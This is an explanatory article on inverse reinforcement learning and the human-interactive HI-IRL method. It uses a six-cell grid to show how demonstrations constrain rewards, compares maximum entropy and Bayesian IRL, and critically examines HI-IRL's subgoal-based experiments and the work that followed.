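# Human-interactive inverse reinforcement learning: teaching a reward function with targeted demonstrations

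## What a demonstration reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an expert is trying to achieve from the expert's behavior. Its output is a reward function, which assigns each state or action a number representing how desirable it is. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving or flying a helicopter. Economists and biologists use it to work out what people and animals want.

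In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the expert usually provides a batch of complete demonstrations before learning starts. In human-interactive IRL, the learner first learns from a little data, and the expert then demonstrates only selected parts of the task, such as a stretch where the learner keeps failing or a state where it is unsure what to do. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) named one such method HI-IRL in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The approach helps only if some demonstrations narrow down the reward much more than others do, and a grid of six cells shows that this can happen.

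### A task in six cells

The grid comes from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019). The labels X and Y mark two possible starting points.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | white, goal | grey | white, start Y |
| **Bottom** | white | white, start X | white |

Each cell is a state. In every state the agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Here every probability is 0 or 1, because every move succeeds except a move off the edge, which leaves the agent where it was. On a slippery floor, the action "left" might move the agent left only nine times in ten. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random with given probabilities.

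The reward depends only on colour. Entering a white cell gives a reward of *w*, entering the grey cell gives *g*, and the episode ends at the goal. In larger problems, designers describe each state by a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so learning the reward means learning the weights. Many tasks also have a discount factor, a number γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value after one step and 0.81 after two. Together, the states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount form a Markov decision process.

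Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for the best policy. Suppose the reward is *w* = −1 for entering a white cell and *g* = −5 for entering the grey cell, without discounting. From Y, the short route to the goal crosses the grey cell and has a total reward of −6, while the long route enters four white cells and has a total of −4, so the best policy takes the long route. IRL observes that route and looks for *w* and *g*. The learner usually knows everything about the task except the reward.

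An agent that has learned the reward can plan again when the environment changes. Suppose an agent instead copied the expert's actions in this grid into a short table: at Y go down, at the bottom right go left, and so on. If we then put a wall in the bottom middle cell, the table still sends the agent down and then left, into the wall, forever. An agent that had learned *w* and *g* would plan a new path through the grey cell, the only remaining route. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) make this argument in general terms in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they say the reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task.

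### What one choice rules out

Start the expert at X. Two routes to the goal are equally short. One goes left and then up, through two white cells; the other goes up and then left, through the grey cell and one white one. The expert takes the white route. If the expert is choosing well, the white route is at least as good as the other:

*w* + *w* ≥ *g* + *w*, and so *g* ≤ *w*.

The choice between these routes reveals only that grey is no better than white. Grey may be a little worse, catastrophically worse, or exactly as good, in which case the expert merely broke a tie.

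Start the expert at Y instead. The expert walks down, left, left and up, entering four white cells, when two steps through one grey and one white cell would have done:

4*w* ≥ *g* + *w*, and so *g* ≤ 3*w*.

If white is worth −1, the first demonstration shows that grey is worth at most −1, and the second shows that it is worth at most −3. The second gives a tighter bound because the expert crosses three extra white cells to avoid one grey cell. It also includes all the information in the first, since the walk from Y passes through X and repeats the same two moves from there.

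With γ = 0.9, Brown and Niekum get a slightly weaker bound, *g* ≤ 2.539*w*. Discounting makes the later cells of the detour count for less, so the expert's willingness to walk them is weaker evidence that it dislikes grey. They also derive *w* ≤ 0, because if white cells gave a positive reward, the expert would do better to keep collecting it than to end the episode.

The same reasoning works for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. For each feature, take the difference between the amount the agent can expect to meet after the expert's action and the amount it can expect to meet after an alternative action. The weighted sum of these differences must be zero or more. In the example, the expert's route has four white and no grey and the alternative has one of each, so the difference is (3, −1), which gives 3*w* − *g* ≥ 0. Geometrically, each inequality rules out the weights on one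 side of a plane through the origin. A set of demonstrations leaves the region of weights that satisfy every inequality. Brown and Niekum call the region that a complete policy leaves its behavioural equivalence class, and in this grid the single walk from Y is enough to narrow the weights to that region.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even that region is large. If *w* is −1, grey could be −3.5, −5 or −500 and the expert would walk the same way. No further demonstration in this grid could distinguish these values, because no detour there is long enough to make the grey cell worth crossing.

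*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this as one of three sources of ambiguity. Another is scale, since multiplying both weights by ten leaves every comparison unchanged. The third is the trivial reward that is the same everywhere and so makes all behaviour equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) points out that a solver enforcing only the inequalities may return a trivial reward. Its remedy is to pick, among the rewards that fit, one that puts the largest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be bad.

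In a task that can end, adding the same constant to every reward can change which route is best. Setting both weights to zero makes every route in the grid equally good, but setting both to −1 makes the shortest route best, so the agent will cut through the grey cell from Y. Adding a constant can also spoil a reward that already works. If *w* = −1 and *g* = −5, subtracting ten from each gives the long route a total reward of −44 and the short route −26, so the agent switches to the short one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, states that constant shifts are harmless only where the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise under control.

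A subtler ambiguity is called potential shaping. Suppose the agent gains 5 for stepping into the bottom row of the grid and loses 5 for stepping out. Any route from Y to the goal that enters the row must also leave it, so the two amounts cancel, and every route from X has the same net loss of 5. The best policy therefore stays the same, even though the reward looks quite different. More generally, one can assign any number Φ to each state and add Φ(current state) − γ·Φ(next state) to the reward, averaging over next states where the dynamics are random, without changing behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents the matching theorem, which goes back to work in econometrics. It states that for an expert who picks actions at random with a fixed preference for better ones, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a term of this form.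 More data does not resolve the ambiguity, because watching the expert shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards at state-action pairs the expert never reaches can also vary freely.

Identifying the reward requires additional information. Econometricians typically assume they already know the reward of one action in each state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the price of a new engine provides this known reward, and the remaining rewards can then be inferred from behaviour. One can also restrict the form of the reward, as in the grid, where it depends only on colour, or observe the expert under several dynamics.

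### Two rules for learning from imperfect experts

People make mistakes, and a single careless step through the grey cell from X would permanently contradict the strict inequality *g* < *w*. Most methods in this field therefore assume an expert who tends to behave well but does not always do so, and they learn by one of two rules.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigns a probability to each whole path. In a task without randomness the probability is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. Learning means adjusting the weights until the demonstrated paths become as probable as possible. The gradient has a simple form. For each feature it is

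(what the learner expects to meet under its current reward) − (what the expert met in the demonstrations),

and the algorithm takes a step against it. Ziebart and colleagues write the difference the other way round and step along it, which comes to the same thing. Behind both terms are visitation frequencies: how often, on average, the expert or the learner's current policy visits each state. The learner's frequencies take two passes through the task, one backwards from the end to turn rewards into action probabilities, and one forwards from the start to see where those actions lead.

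In the grid, suppose the white weight is fixed at −1, the grey weight starts at −1, and only the two direct routes from Y are considered. The short route has a total reward of −2 and the long one −4, so the learner gives the short route a probability of 0.88 and expects 0.88 visits to the grey cell. The expert made none, so the step lowers the grey weight, and the short route becomes less likely. When the grey weight reaches −5, the learner still expects 0.12 visits, and the weight keeps falling, ever more slowly. Because the expert never enters the grey cell, there is no value at which the weight stops falling, just as the inequalities gave it no lower bound. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimiser with a built-in regularising effect on the weights, which limits this drift.

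Their own test was much larger than a grid, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. From these traces they learned how drivers weigh road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the predicted fastest route. These were offline demonstrations, since the drivers were doing their jobs and nobody chose the trips for what they would teach. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, assumes an expert who values some randomness in each choice of action. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

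Bayesian IRL, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, keeps a probability distribution over rewards and does not settle on a single one. It begins with a prior, which expresses what the learner believes before seeing anything, and updates it with each state-action pair in the demonstrations. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward an agent collects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The expert picks action a with probability

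exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all actions b available in s.

This formula is the softmax, and an expert who follows it is Boltzmann-rational. The coefficient β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all its state-action pairs. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the learner's distribution over reward functions after seeing the demonstrations.

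In this example, the reward for grey has three candidate values, equally likely at the start, and the reward for white is −1. The expert steps down from Y, onto the longer route. If we exclude the two moves that only bump into the edge, that step has the following effect.

| Grey is worth | Chance of stepping down, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 1 | Chance of stepping down, β = 5 | Posterior, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
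| −2 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| −3.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| −5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | nearly 1 | 0.52 |

With a reliable expert, the step nearly eliminates −2, which violates *g* ≤ 3*w*, but hardly distinguishes −3.5 from −5. Brown and Niekum show that the softmax likelihood becomes the hard inequality in the limit of a perfect expert. The less reliable expert leaves −2 possible but does more to separate −3.5 from −5. This expert errs more often when errors lose less reward, so the demonstration carries information about the size of the loss, and in this respect a perfect expert is a worse teacher. The scale of the reward remains ambiguous, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and most methods take β as given.

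Computing a posterior over many weights takes a lot of computation because the task must be solved again for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples by moving through the space of rewards in small steps, updating the old policy when a step makes it no longer optimal. They also prove that an agent can minimize its average loss over the posterior by acting optimally for the mean of the sampled rewards.

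The two rules can assign different probabilities to the same expert behavior. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first step. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. The softmax over actions splits the probability at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a flaw in the action-level model, which also did slightly worse on the taxi data, matching 77.3% of the distance. But the action-level model has an advantage for interactive teaching. Every state-action pair contributes its own factor, so the learner can use one answer about one state as readily as a full trajectory.

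### How to compare ways of teaching

The main promise of interactive IRL is that it needs fewer demonstrations, but the size of the reduction depends on how demonstrations are counted. The walk from X is two steps long and the walk from Y is four, so the better demonstration is twice as long in steps, or equivalently in state-action pairs, though each walk is a single trajectory. Brown and Niekum allow either count in their definition of teaching cost. A method that asks for many short pieces will seem to need little demonstration when measured in steps and a lot when measured in trajectories, so any claimed reduction should come with its unit and baseline.

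Human effort needs to be accounted for separately, because neither the number of demonstrations nor the number of state-action pairs measures it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) observe in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a driver may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots with the right action, even though the drive contains far more state-action pairs. Some methods also require work that a count of demonstrations leaves out, such as dividing the task into parts or watching the learner to see where it fails.

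The quality of a learned reward can be measured in several ways. The most common measure is regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one. Suppose the true values are −1 for white and −5 for grey, and a learner that has seen only the walk from X estimates grey at −2. It acts optimally from X, but from Y it takes the short cut and gets a total reward of −6 when it could have got −4, so its regret is 2. A second learner that has seen the walk from Y and estimates grey at −10 has no regret anywhere in the grid.

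Yet −10 is a poor estimate of −5. This is a different kind of failure, measured by distance from the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their method's policy comes close to the expert's performance, even though the method may never recover the expert's reward. Bajgar and colleagues point out that once the learner knows that one action beats another in some state, further questions there cannot improve its policy, though they might still sharpen its estimate of the reward. A naive comparison of numbers would also penalize a learner that returns −2 and −10 for true values of −1 and −5, although it has only doubled the scale. Moreover, distance can be measured only when the true reward is known, which in practice means in experiments with a simulated expert, a program that supplies the demonstrations in place of a person.

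Changing the conditions exposes the error in the second learner's estimate. If the detour grows from four white cells to eight, the best route crosses the grey cell for a total reward of −6, but the learner whose estimate is −10 still takes the detour and gets −8. Transfer to new conditions is the most demanding of these tests, and it is directly relevant to the original reason for learning a reward rather than copying actions.

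### Why alignment researchers care

Bajgar and colleagues start from three principles that Stuart Russell proposed for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Bayesian IRL is one way to apply these principles. The prior represents the agent's initial uncertainty about the preferences, the demonstrations are the human behaviour it learns from, and the agent acts on the posterior.

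Related methods have been applied to language models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learned a reward over eight readable features of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, from 4,000 demonstrations written by a stronger model. A small model trained to copy the demonstrations beat its original version in 79.0% of untied comparisons, and further training on the learned reward raised that to 85.8%. Training on the learned reward without the copying stage reached only 72.1%, so here the reward worked best as an addition to imitation. Unlike copying, learning a reward also produces a set of coefficients that a person can read and question.

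For alignment, a reward that merely produces the right actions may not be good enough. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a wrong reward is acceptable to someone who wants to imitate an expert, as long as it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know what a person values. They also doubt the softmax model of the expert, because real people are averse to risk and discount the future in ways the formula leaves out. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of the expert led to large errors in the inferred reward. Better-chosen demonstrations would not solve this problem, since the learner would misread those too.

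There are practical reasons to choose which situations people demonstrate. Human time is scarce, and, as Bajgar and colleagues note, the risky situations where we most want a machine to behave reliably may be rare in the data people ordinarily produce. A driver can go years without making an emergency stop on ice, but someone can ask for one in a simulator.

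## HI-IRL, a method that asks only for the subtasks the learner fails

In HI-IRL, the expert demonstrates the whole task once or twice, divides it into subtasks, and then demonstrates only the subtasks the learner fails. Pan and colleagues introduced the method with the example of parking a car. A learner may quickly master the road to the parking space but still miss the point where it has to turn into a narrow slot. If the expert demonstrated the whole manoeuvre again, most of the new data would cover road the learner already handles well.

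Pan and colleagues criticize the usual ways of collecting demonstrations on three grounds. Offline demonstrations are sparse where it matters, because people record them without regard to which parts of the task are hard, so even a large collection may contain few examples of a critical turn. They are also redundant, since a learner with a partly correct reward does not need to see again what it can already do. Interactive methods such as DAgger, an algorithm for imitating actions, burden people because, according to Pan and colleagues, they need constant input from the expert. HI-IRL therefore has to use less data than a fixed collection, and less than an expert would provide by showing the whole task whenever the learner fails.

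Hierarchical IRL, introduced by Krishnan and colleagues in 2016, already split a long task into a sequence of shorter ones, but its expert gives no feedback while the learner is learning. Odom and Natarajan, also in 2016, had a person advise the learner about whole clusters of similar states. Pan and colleagues object that this is hard for the person, who has to compromise when the best action differs between states in the same cluster. HI-IRL also requires human effort, because someone must specify where each subtask begins and ends.

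### The algorithm, step by step

The expert starts with one or two full demonstrations, and the learner uses maximum entropy IRL to fit an initial reward function to them. The expert also names the subgoals, which are states that the agent must pass through to complete the task. In an indoor navigation task, the doorway between two rooms is a subgoal because every route from one room to the other goes through it.

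Formally, Pan and colleagues take all the possible trajectories ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₓ from a chosen start to the goal, and define the subgoals as the states that all of them share:

S_sub = ξ₁ ∩ ξ₂ ∩ … ∩ ξₓ.

They also give a looser condition, that an expert's trajectory includes the state with probability close to 1. In a room with two doors, neither door meets either condition. If experts use the doors equally often, each appears in about half of the trajectories, so the intersection contains neither. Pan and colleagues handle this case by treating the doors as a group, since every trajectory passes through one or the other.

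Some tasks have no subgoals. In the six-cell grid, the top and bottom routes from Y to the goal share only their two ends, so there is no cell between them at which to divide the task. If a wall blocks the bottom middle cell, every route must pass through the grey cell, which makes it a subgoal. HI-IRL suits tasks with such bottlenecks, and Pan and colleagues chose all their test environments to have them.

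In a small grid, a program could find the bottlenecks by removing each cell in turn and checking whether the goal can still be reached. In HI-IRL a person picks them out by eye, which is work that ordinary demonstrations do not require. *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) describes the same trade-off for factory robots. A teacher who demonstrates subtasks one at a time also has to define separately how they fit together. The guide recommends subtask demonstrations for complex tasks and full demonstrations for simple ones whose steps follow a fixed order.

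Once it has a first reward and a set of subgoals, the learner practises. It starts from a randomly chosen state and tries to reach each subgoal in order on the way to the goal. Suppose the task runs from A to D with subgoals at B and C. The learner has to get from A to B, then from B to C, then from C to D. On each leg it has a limited number of steps:

limit = (minimum number of steps for the leg) + (allowance).

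If the learner does not finish a leg within the limit, it is "struggling" on that leg, and the expert demonstrates it. If the learner reaches B in time but not C, the expert shows only the stretch from B to C. If it completes every leg, the expert shows nothing. The learner then updates its reward and tries again, for a set number of rounds.

The allowance leaves room for some exploration, and the experimenter has to tune it. In the conference proceedings version of the paper, Pan and colleagues report using 20 extra steps for difficult tasks and 5 for easy ones. The choice has a large effect on how much the expert has to do. On a leg that takes at least ten steps, an allowance of 5 triggers a demonstration if the learner has not arrived after 15 steps, while an allowance of 20 lets it wander for up to 30, three times the shortest route. A generous allowance reduces the number of demonstrations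 partly by accepting worse performance.

Pan and colleagues considered doing without the expert at this stage by letting the learner retry a subtask until it succeeded by chance, then using its successful path as a demonstration. They rejected this because success may take a very long time in a large task, and the path that reaches the subgoal may be a poor one to learn from.

### Learning from failed attempts

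HI-IRL also uses the learner's failed attempts when it updates the reward, treating them as examples of what to avoid. This way of learning from failures comes from Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*. They observed that failures are often easy to collect, for instance when a person is learning a task by trial and error, and that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to complete. In their experiments on simulated and real robot data, adding failed demonstrations led to faster learning and better generalisation than maximum causal entropy IRL, especially when successful demonstrations were few.

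Ordinary maximum entropy IRL adjusts the reward until the learner expects to meet the same features as the expert. Write f_D for the features the expert meets on average in the demonstrations, f_F for the average in the failed attempts, and f_π for what the learner expects under its current policy π. Shiarlis and colleagues keep the requirement that f_π should equal f_D and add a preference for policies whose features differ from f_F. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, the learner maximises

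H + w·z − (λ/2)‖w‖², where z = f_π − f_F.

H is the entropy, which measures how random the behaviour is. The original method also maximises it. The vector z is the gap between the learner's behaviour and the failures, *w* sets how much each part of that gap counts, and λ is a positive number that keeps *w* from growing without limit. For a given policy, the best choice is *w* = z/λ. The two added terms then equal ‖z‖²/(2λ), so the learner gets a bonus proportional to the square of its distance from the failures.

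The reward then has two sets of weights, one for the demonstrations and one for the failures:

θ_d ← θ_d − α(f_π − f_D)

θ_f = (f_π − f_F)/λ

The demonstration weights θ_d change by small steps of size α and stop changing when the learner matches the expert. The learner calculates the failure weights θ_f from scratch on every pass. A state's reward is the weighted sum of its features under both sets of weights.

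For example, a learner might have to leave a corridor through a doorway but keep turning into an alcove. The table gives invented numbers for the learner's expected visits to each place, its visits during failed attempts, and the resulting failure weight.

| | Expected visits under the current policy | Average visits in failed attempts | Failure weight, λ = 10 | Failure weight, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
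| Corridor | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcove | 2 | 6 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Doorway | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.25 |

The failure term lowers the reward of the alcove and slightly raises that of the doorway. It does not change the corridor's reward, even though every failed attempt passed through the corridor, because the current policy visits it just as often. This matters in HI-IRL because a failed attempt may contain many good steps before the mistake.

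Unlike the demonstration term, the failure term does not shrink as the learner improves. If the learner stops entering the alcove, the gap there grows from −4 to −6 and the penalty increases. The learner starts with a high λ, which keeps the failure weights small, and multiplies it by a constant factor on each pass until it reaches a minimum. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, this schedule lets the learner find good weights for the successful demonstrations before it gives more attention to the failures.

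*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that the original method requires someone to label each demonstration as a success or a failure, and requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features known in advance. HI-IRL avoids both requirements. It uses the step limit to label attempts, counting any that run out of time as failures. This is convenient but crude, because an attempt that would have arrived one step after the limit gets the same label as one that went in circles.

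Pan and colleagues use a neural network that takes an image of the environment and outputs a reward, so they don't have to specify features. Training lowers the reward for states the learner visits more often than the expert does and raises it for states the learner visits less often. HI-IRL uses the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as the features for the failure term. These features change as the network trains, but the learner recalculates the failure weights on every pass anyway.

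The method of Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) adds up features over a whole failed attempt, regardless of when things went wrong. *TW-CRL* (2025), which also learns from successes and failures, uses the timing of events in both. It criticises the 2016 method for not fully analysing patterns of failure. HI-IRL's division into legs helps somewhat, since it at least shows on which leg the failure happened.

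### Counting the demonstrated steps

Suppose a task has three legs of ten steps each, and the learner fails the middle leg twice before getting it right. With HI-IRL, the expert demonstrates the whole task once and the middle leg twice, for a total of 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 steps. An expert who showed the whole task after each failure would demonstrate 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 steps. HI-IRL saves 40 steps, or 44%.

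| | HI-IRL | Whole task each time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated steps | 50 | 90 |
| Separate demonstrations | 3 | 3 |
| Subgoals to name | 2 | 0 |

HI-IRL's only saving here is that the later demonstrations are shorter. The number of demonstrations stays the same, because each failure leads to one new demonstration under either scheme. Shorter demonstrations would help little if setting one up took longer than carrying it out, as it might with a robot arm that someone has to move into position first.

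The saving also depends on how failures are spread over the task. With three equal legs, demonstrating one leg takes a third as many steps as a full demonstration, so the saving approaches two thirds as the learner goes through more rounds in which it fails only one leg. If the learner failed all three legs in both rounds, the expert would have to demonstrate all of them twice, and the total would again be 90 steps.

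The figure of 90 is also right only if a learner that sees the whole task again fails just as often as one that sees only the middle leg. It may not, because a full demonstration from a new starting point can also teach the learner about the other legs and prevent later failures there. Suppose the learner would fail each leg once, in three successive rounds. HI-IRL then uses 30 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 60 steps. If one extra full demonstration would have fixed all three legs, showing the whole task also uses 60 steps, and the learner learns the task two rounds sooner.

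These counts exclude the work of naming subgoals and watching the learner. With an allowance of 5, each failed attempt at the middle leg lasts 15 steps. If every round starts from the beginning and stops at the first failure, the learner takes at least 25 steps in each of the two failed rounds and 30 in the successful one, for a total of at least 80. A person judging the attempts by eye would therefore watch at least 80 steps to save 40 steps of demonstration. A program can monitor the attempts instead if it is given the expected length of each leg.

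### Tests in grids and a car park

Pan and colleagues tested HI-IRL on four tasks. Three were grids of 12×12, 16×16 and 32×32 cells with obstacles, where the agent had to reach a target cell. In the fourth, a simulated car had to drive up to a parking space, turn and drive in without hitting anything. The car's state was its position and orientation, which gave about 5,000 possible states, roughly five times as many as the largest grid had. The agent had five actions in every task. In the grids it could move in four directions or stay put, and the car could move forwards or backwards, rotate left or right, or stay put. A person marked the subgoals in each environment. For the car, one subgoal was to stop at a spot near the parking space so that it could turn safely.

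They compared HI-IRL with three baselines:

| Method | What the expert demonstrates | Result reported for the grids |
|---|---|---|
| Offline maximum entropy IRL | A fixed collection of full demonstrations, with no interaction | Worse than the other methods |
| Interaction without subgoals | The whole task, whenever the learner struggles with it | Slightly better than HI-IRL early in training at 32×32; similar performance later, with more demonstrated steps |
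| Interaction with random subgoals | The failed legs between randomly chosen states | Similar to HI-IRL at 12×12; failed at 16×16 |

The offline method trained on a pool of demonstrations, and each interactive method began with one drawn at random from that pool. To test the learned rewards, Pan and colleagues placed the agent in the top left region of the grid, at starting points not in the training data, and counted its steps to the destination used in training. They ran each test five times and took the mean. In the parking task, HI-IRL came close to the best possible performance with less demonstration than the baselines needed.

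The paper presents these results only as curves, with demonstrated steps on one axis and the steps the agent needed on the other. According to the abstract, HI-IRL needs "only a fraction of the demonstration data" that the baseline needs, but the text never gives the fraction. So there is no published percentage to compare with the 44% in the worked example, and the saving may well have varied a lot between the four tasks.

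In the smallest grid, 12×12, random subgoals worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. Pan and colleagues explain that a random subgoal can land near a real bottleneck by chance, which is more likely among at most 144 cells than among 256. At this size, then, the benefit came from breaking the task up at all, or from luck, and the person's judgement about where to break it added little.

At 32×32, the learner that saw the whole task after each failure was slightly ahead of HI-IRL early in training. This may be because full demonstrations teach more per failure. After a single demonstration, the learner has seen very little of a large grid, so another complete route shows it a lot that is new. Showing only the failed subtask should be more useful later, when the learner already knows most of the task. Pan and colleagues emphasise that HI-IRL reached similar performance with fewer demonstrated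 steps, but someone who can only interact with the learner a few times might still prefer to demonstrate the whole task.

### Other explanations for the results

The comparison with offline IRL is the weakest of the three. All four methods used the same learning rate and number of training iterations. Pan and colleagues suggest that the offline method did worse because it had much more data and may have needed more iterations. Its demonstrations were all optimal, so more of them should not make a fully trained reward worse. If the method had not finished training, its poor result is weak evidence about whether offline demonstrations contain enough information.

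The interactive methods may also have trained for longer. HI-IRL begins each round with the reward from the round before, and the paper does not specify whether "the same number of iterations" applies to each round or to the whole of training. If it applies to each round, a learner with ten rounds gets ten times as many updates as the offline method. The offline baseline also learned nothing from failures, since it never attempted the task during training. Any advantage over it could therefore come from better-chosen demonstrations, the failure term or extra training. A fairer test would give the demonstrations that HI-IRL collected to an ordinary offline learner, train both until they stopped improving, and measure how much of the difference remained.

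Interaction without subgoals is a better baseline, because Pan and colleagues describe it as similar to HI-IRL except that the learner attempts the whole task and the expert demonstrates all of it. This comparison is the most relevant to the claim that partial demonstrations save effort. But the axis shows only the number of demonstrated steps, so it leaves out the person's work in marking subgoals, which the baseline did not need.

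How much luck was involved is also hard to tell. Pan and colleagues describe training a reward on a given number of demonstrations, then evaluating it on the same test task five times. Repeating the evaluation would average out chance in the agent's moves during the test, but not chance in training, such as which demonstration came first or where the random subgoals fell. A single unlucky draw at 16×16 could have made random subgoals look worse than they usually are. Repeating the whole experiment with many different draws would have settled this, and would have taken little compute in a 16×16 grid.

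Pan and colleagues say they found that the failure term improves the inferred reward, but they report no results for HI-IRL without it either. Experiments by Shiarlis and colleagues provide better evidence that learning from failures can help. Their gains were largest when successful demonstrations were scarce, as they are when HI-IRL starts.

People did little of the teaching in the experiments. They chose the subgoals and the starting points for the tests, and a program produced the demonstrations using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding the shortest path on a map. This simulated expert never makes a mistake or gets tired, and it can begin a demonstration from any state without any setup. A person asked to show only the turn into a parking space would first have to get the car into position. People might also demonstrate a short leg differently when they do it on its own, for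 instance by stopping at the subgoal when they would normally drive through it. Because the demonstrations were all simulated, the experiments couldn't test whether this matters.

To decide whether the learner is struggling, HI-IRL needs the minimum number of steps for each leg, which the same algorithm, Dijkstra's, can calculate from a complete map. But someone who has the map and cares only about the length of the route can plan it with a program and doesn't need IRL. People use IRL when the best route depends on preferences that nobody has written down, and then the shortest route is the wrong standard for judging the learner.

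In the six-cell grid, the learner that had seen only the walk from X took the two-step short cut from Y, where the expert takes the four-step detour. This learner would pass the struggle test, so HI-IRL would never request the demonstration that would correct it. A learner with exactly the right reward would take four steps and, with an allowance of 1, would count as struggling. A larger allowance avoids the second error but not the first. The problem could not arise in Pan and colleagues' grid tests, because obstacles were not part of the state space and the simulated expert always took the shortest path.

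One possible repair is to replace the calculated minimum for each leg with the number of steps in the expert's first demonstration, which shows an acceptable route, at least for attempts from a similar starting point. A person could also judge the attempts directly and object to any route through the grey cell, however fast it was. Pan and colleagues tested neither, and the second would bring back the work of watching every attempt.

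Finally, the tests measure the agent's performance by counting its extra steps beyond the shortest path. This is a sensible measure when the expert cares only about the length of the route, because the extra steps are then the agent's regret. But it does not show how close the learned reward is to the true one, or whether the agent could plan well in a changed environment. The agent started from new places but in the same grid and with the same destination, so a policy that had only learned the way to that destination would also have done well. Pan and colleagues argue that subgoals deserve a higher reward than the states around them, but the experiments do not test this claim separately.

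The HI-IRL paper presents the parking result as evidence that the method copes with large tasks. The parking task's five thousand states are few enough for a program to calculate how often the agent visits each one, which maximum entropy IRL has to do repeatedly. A robot arm with six joints, each with 100 possible positions, has a trillion states. HI-IRL would need a different way of estimating visits to work on such an arm.

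### Work since 2018

Pan and colleagues hoped to try HI-IRL on a real robot and to find a way to divide tasks automatically. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of HI-IRL or tested it on a robot. Other researchers have taken up parts of the idea separately.

In *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2023), the learner chooses its own subgoals. It trains several neural networks to estimate how much reward it can expect from each point on an expert's trajectory. Where their estimates differ widely, the learner has little experience. The learner moves along the trajectory from the start, keeping a running average of this difference, and its next subgoal is the first state where the difference jumps well above that average. It trains on a reward that draws it to that state, then checks the trajectory again, and stops when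 no such jumps remain.

These subgoals are different from the ones in HI-IRL, where a subgoal such as a doorway is a bottleneck for every learner. A subgoal in the method of Liu and colleagues marks the limit of what one particular learner can currently do, and it moves forward as the learner improves. Their method doesn't need a person to divide the task or a shortest path to compare against. It performed better than existing methods on standard simulated control tasks and in simulated driving, and it still did well with only one expert trajectory. But the expert never provides new demonstrations. If that one trajectory contains no good example of the difficult part, the learner can find out where it is weak and still have no way to request the demonstration it needs.

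*Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro, 2023) also tested with people the idea of demonstrating only what is missing, though its system does not learn a reward. Its robots plan by chaining together known skills, each with a description of when it applies and what it changes. In one example, a robot has to put a plate away in a closed drawer. It has a skill for storing a plate in an open drawer but none for opening the drawer, so it can't find a plan. The system searches for the smallest change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable, which here is having the drawer open. It then asks the person to demonstrate only how to make that change.

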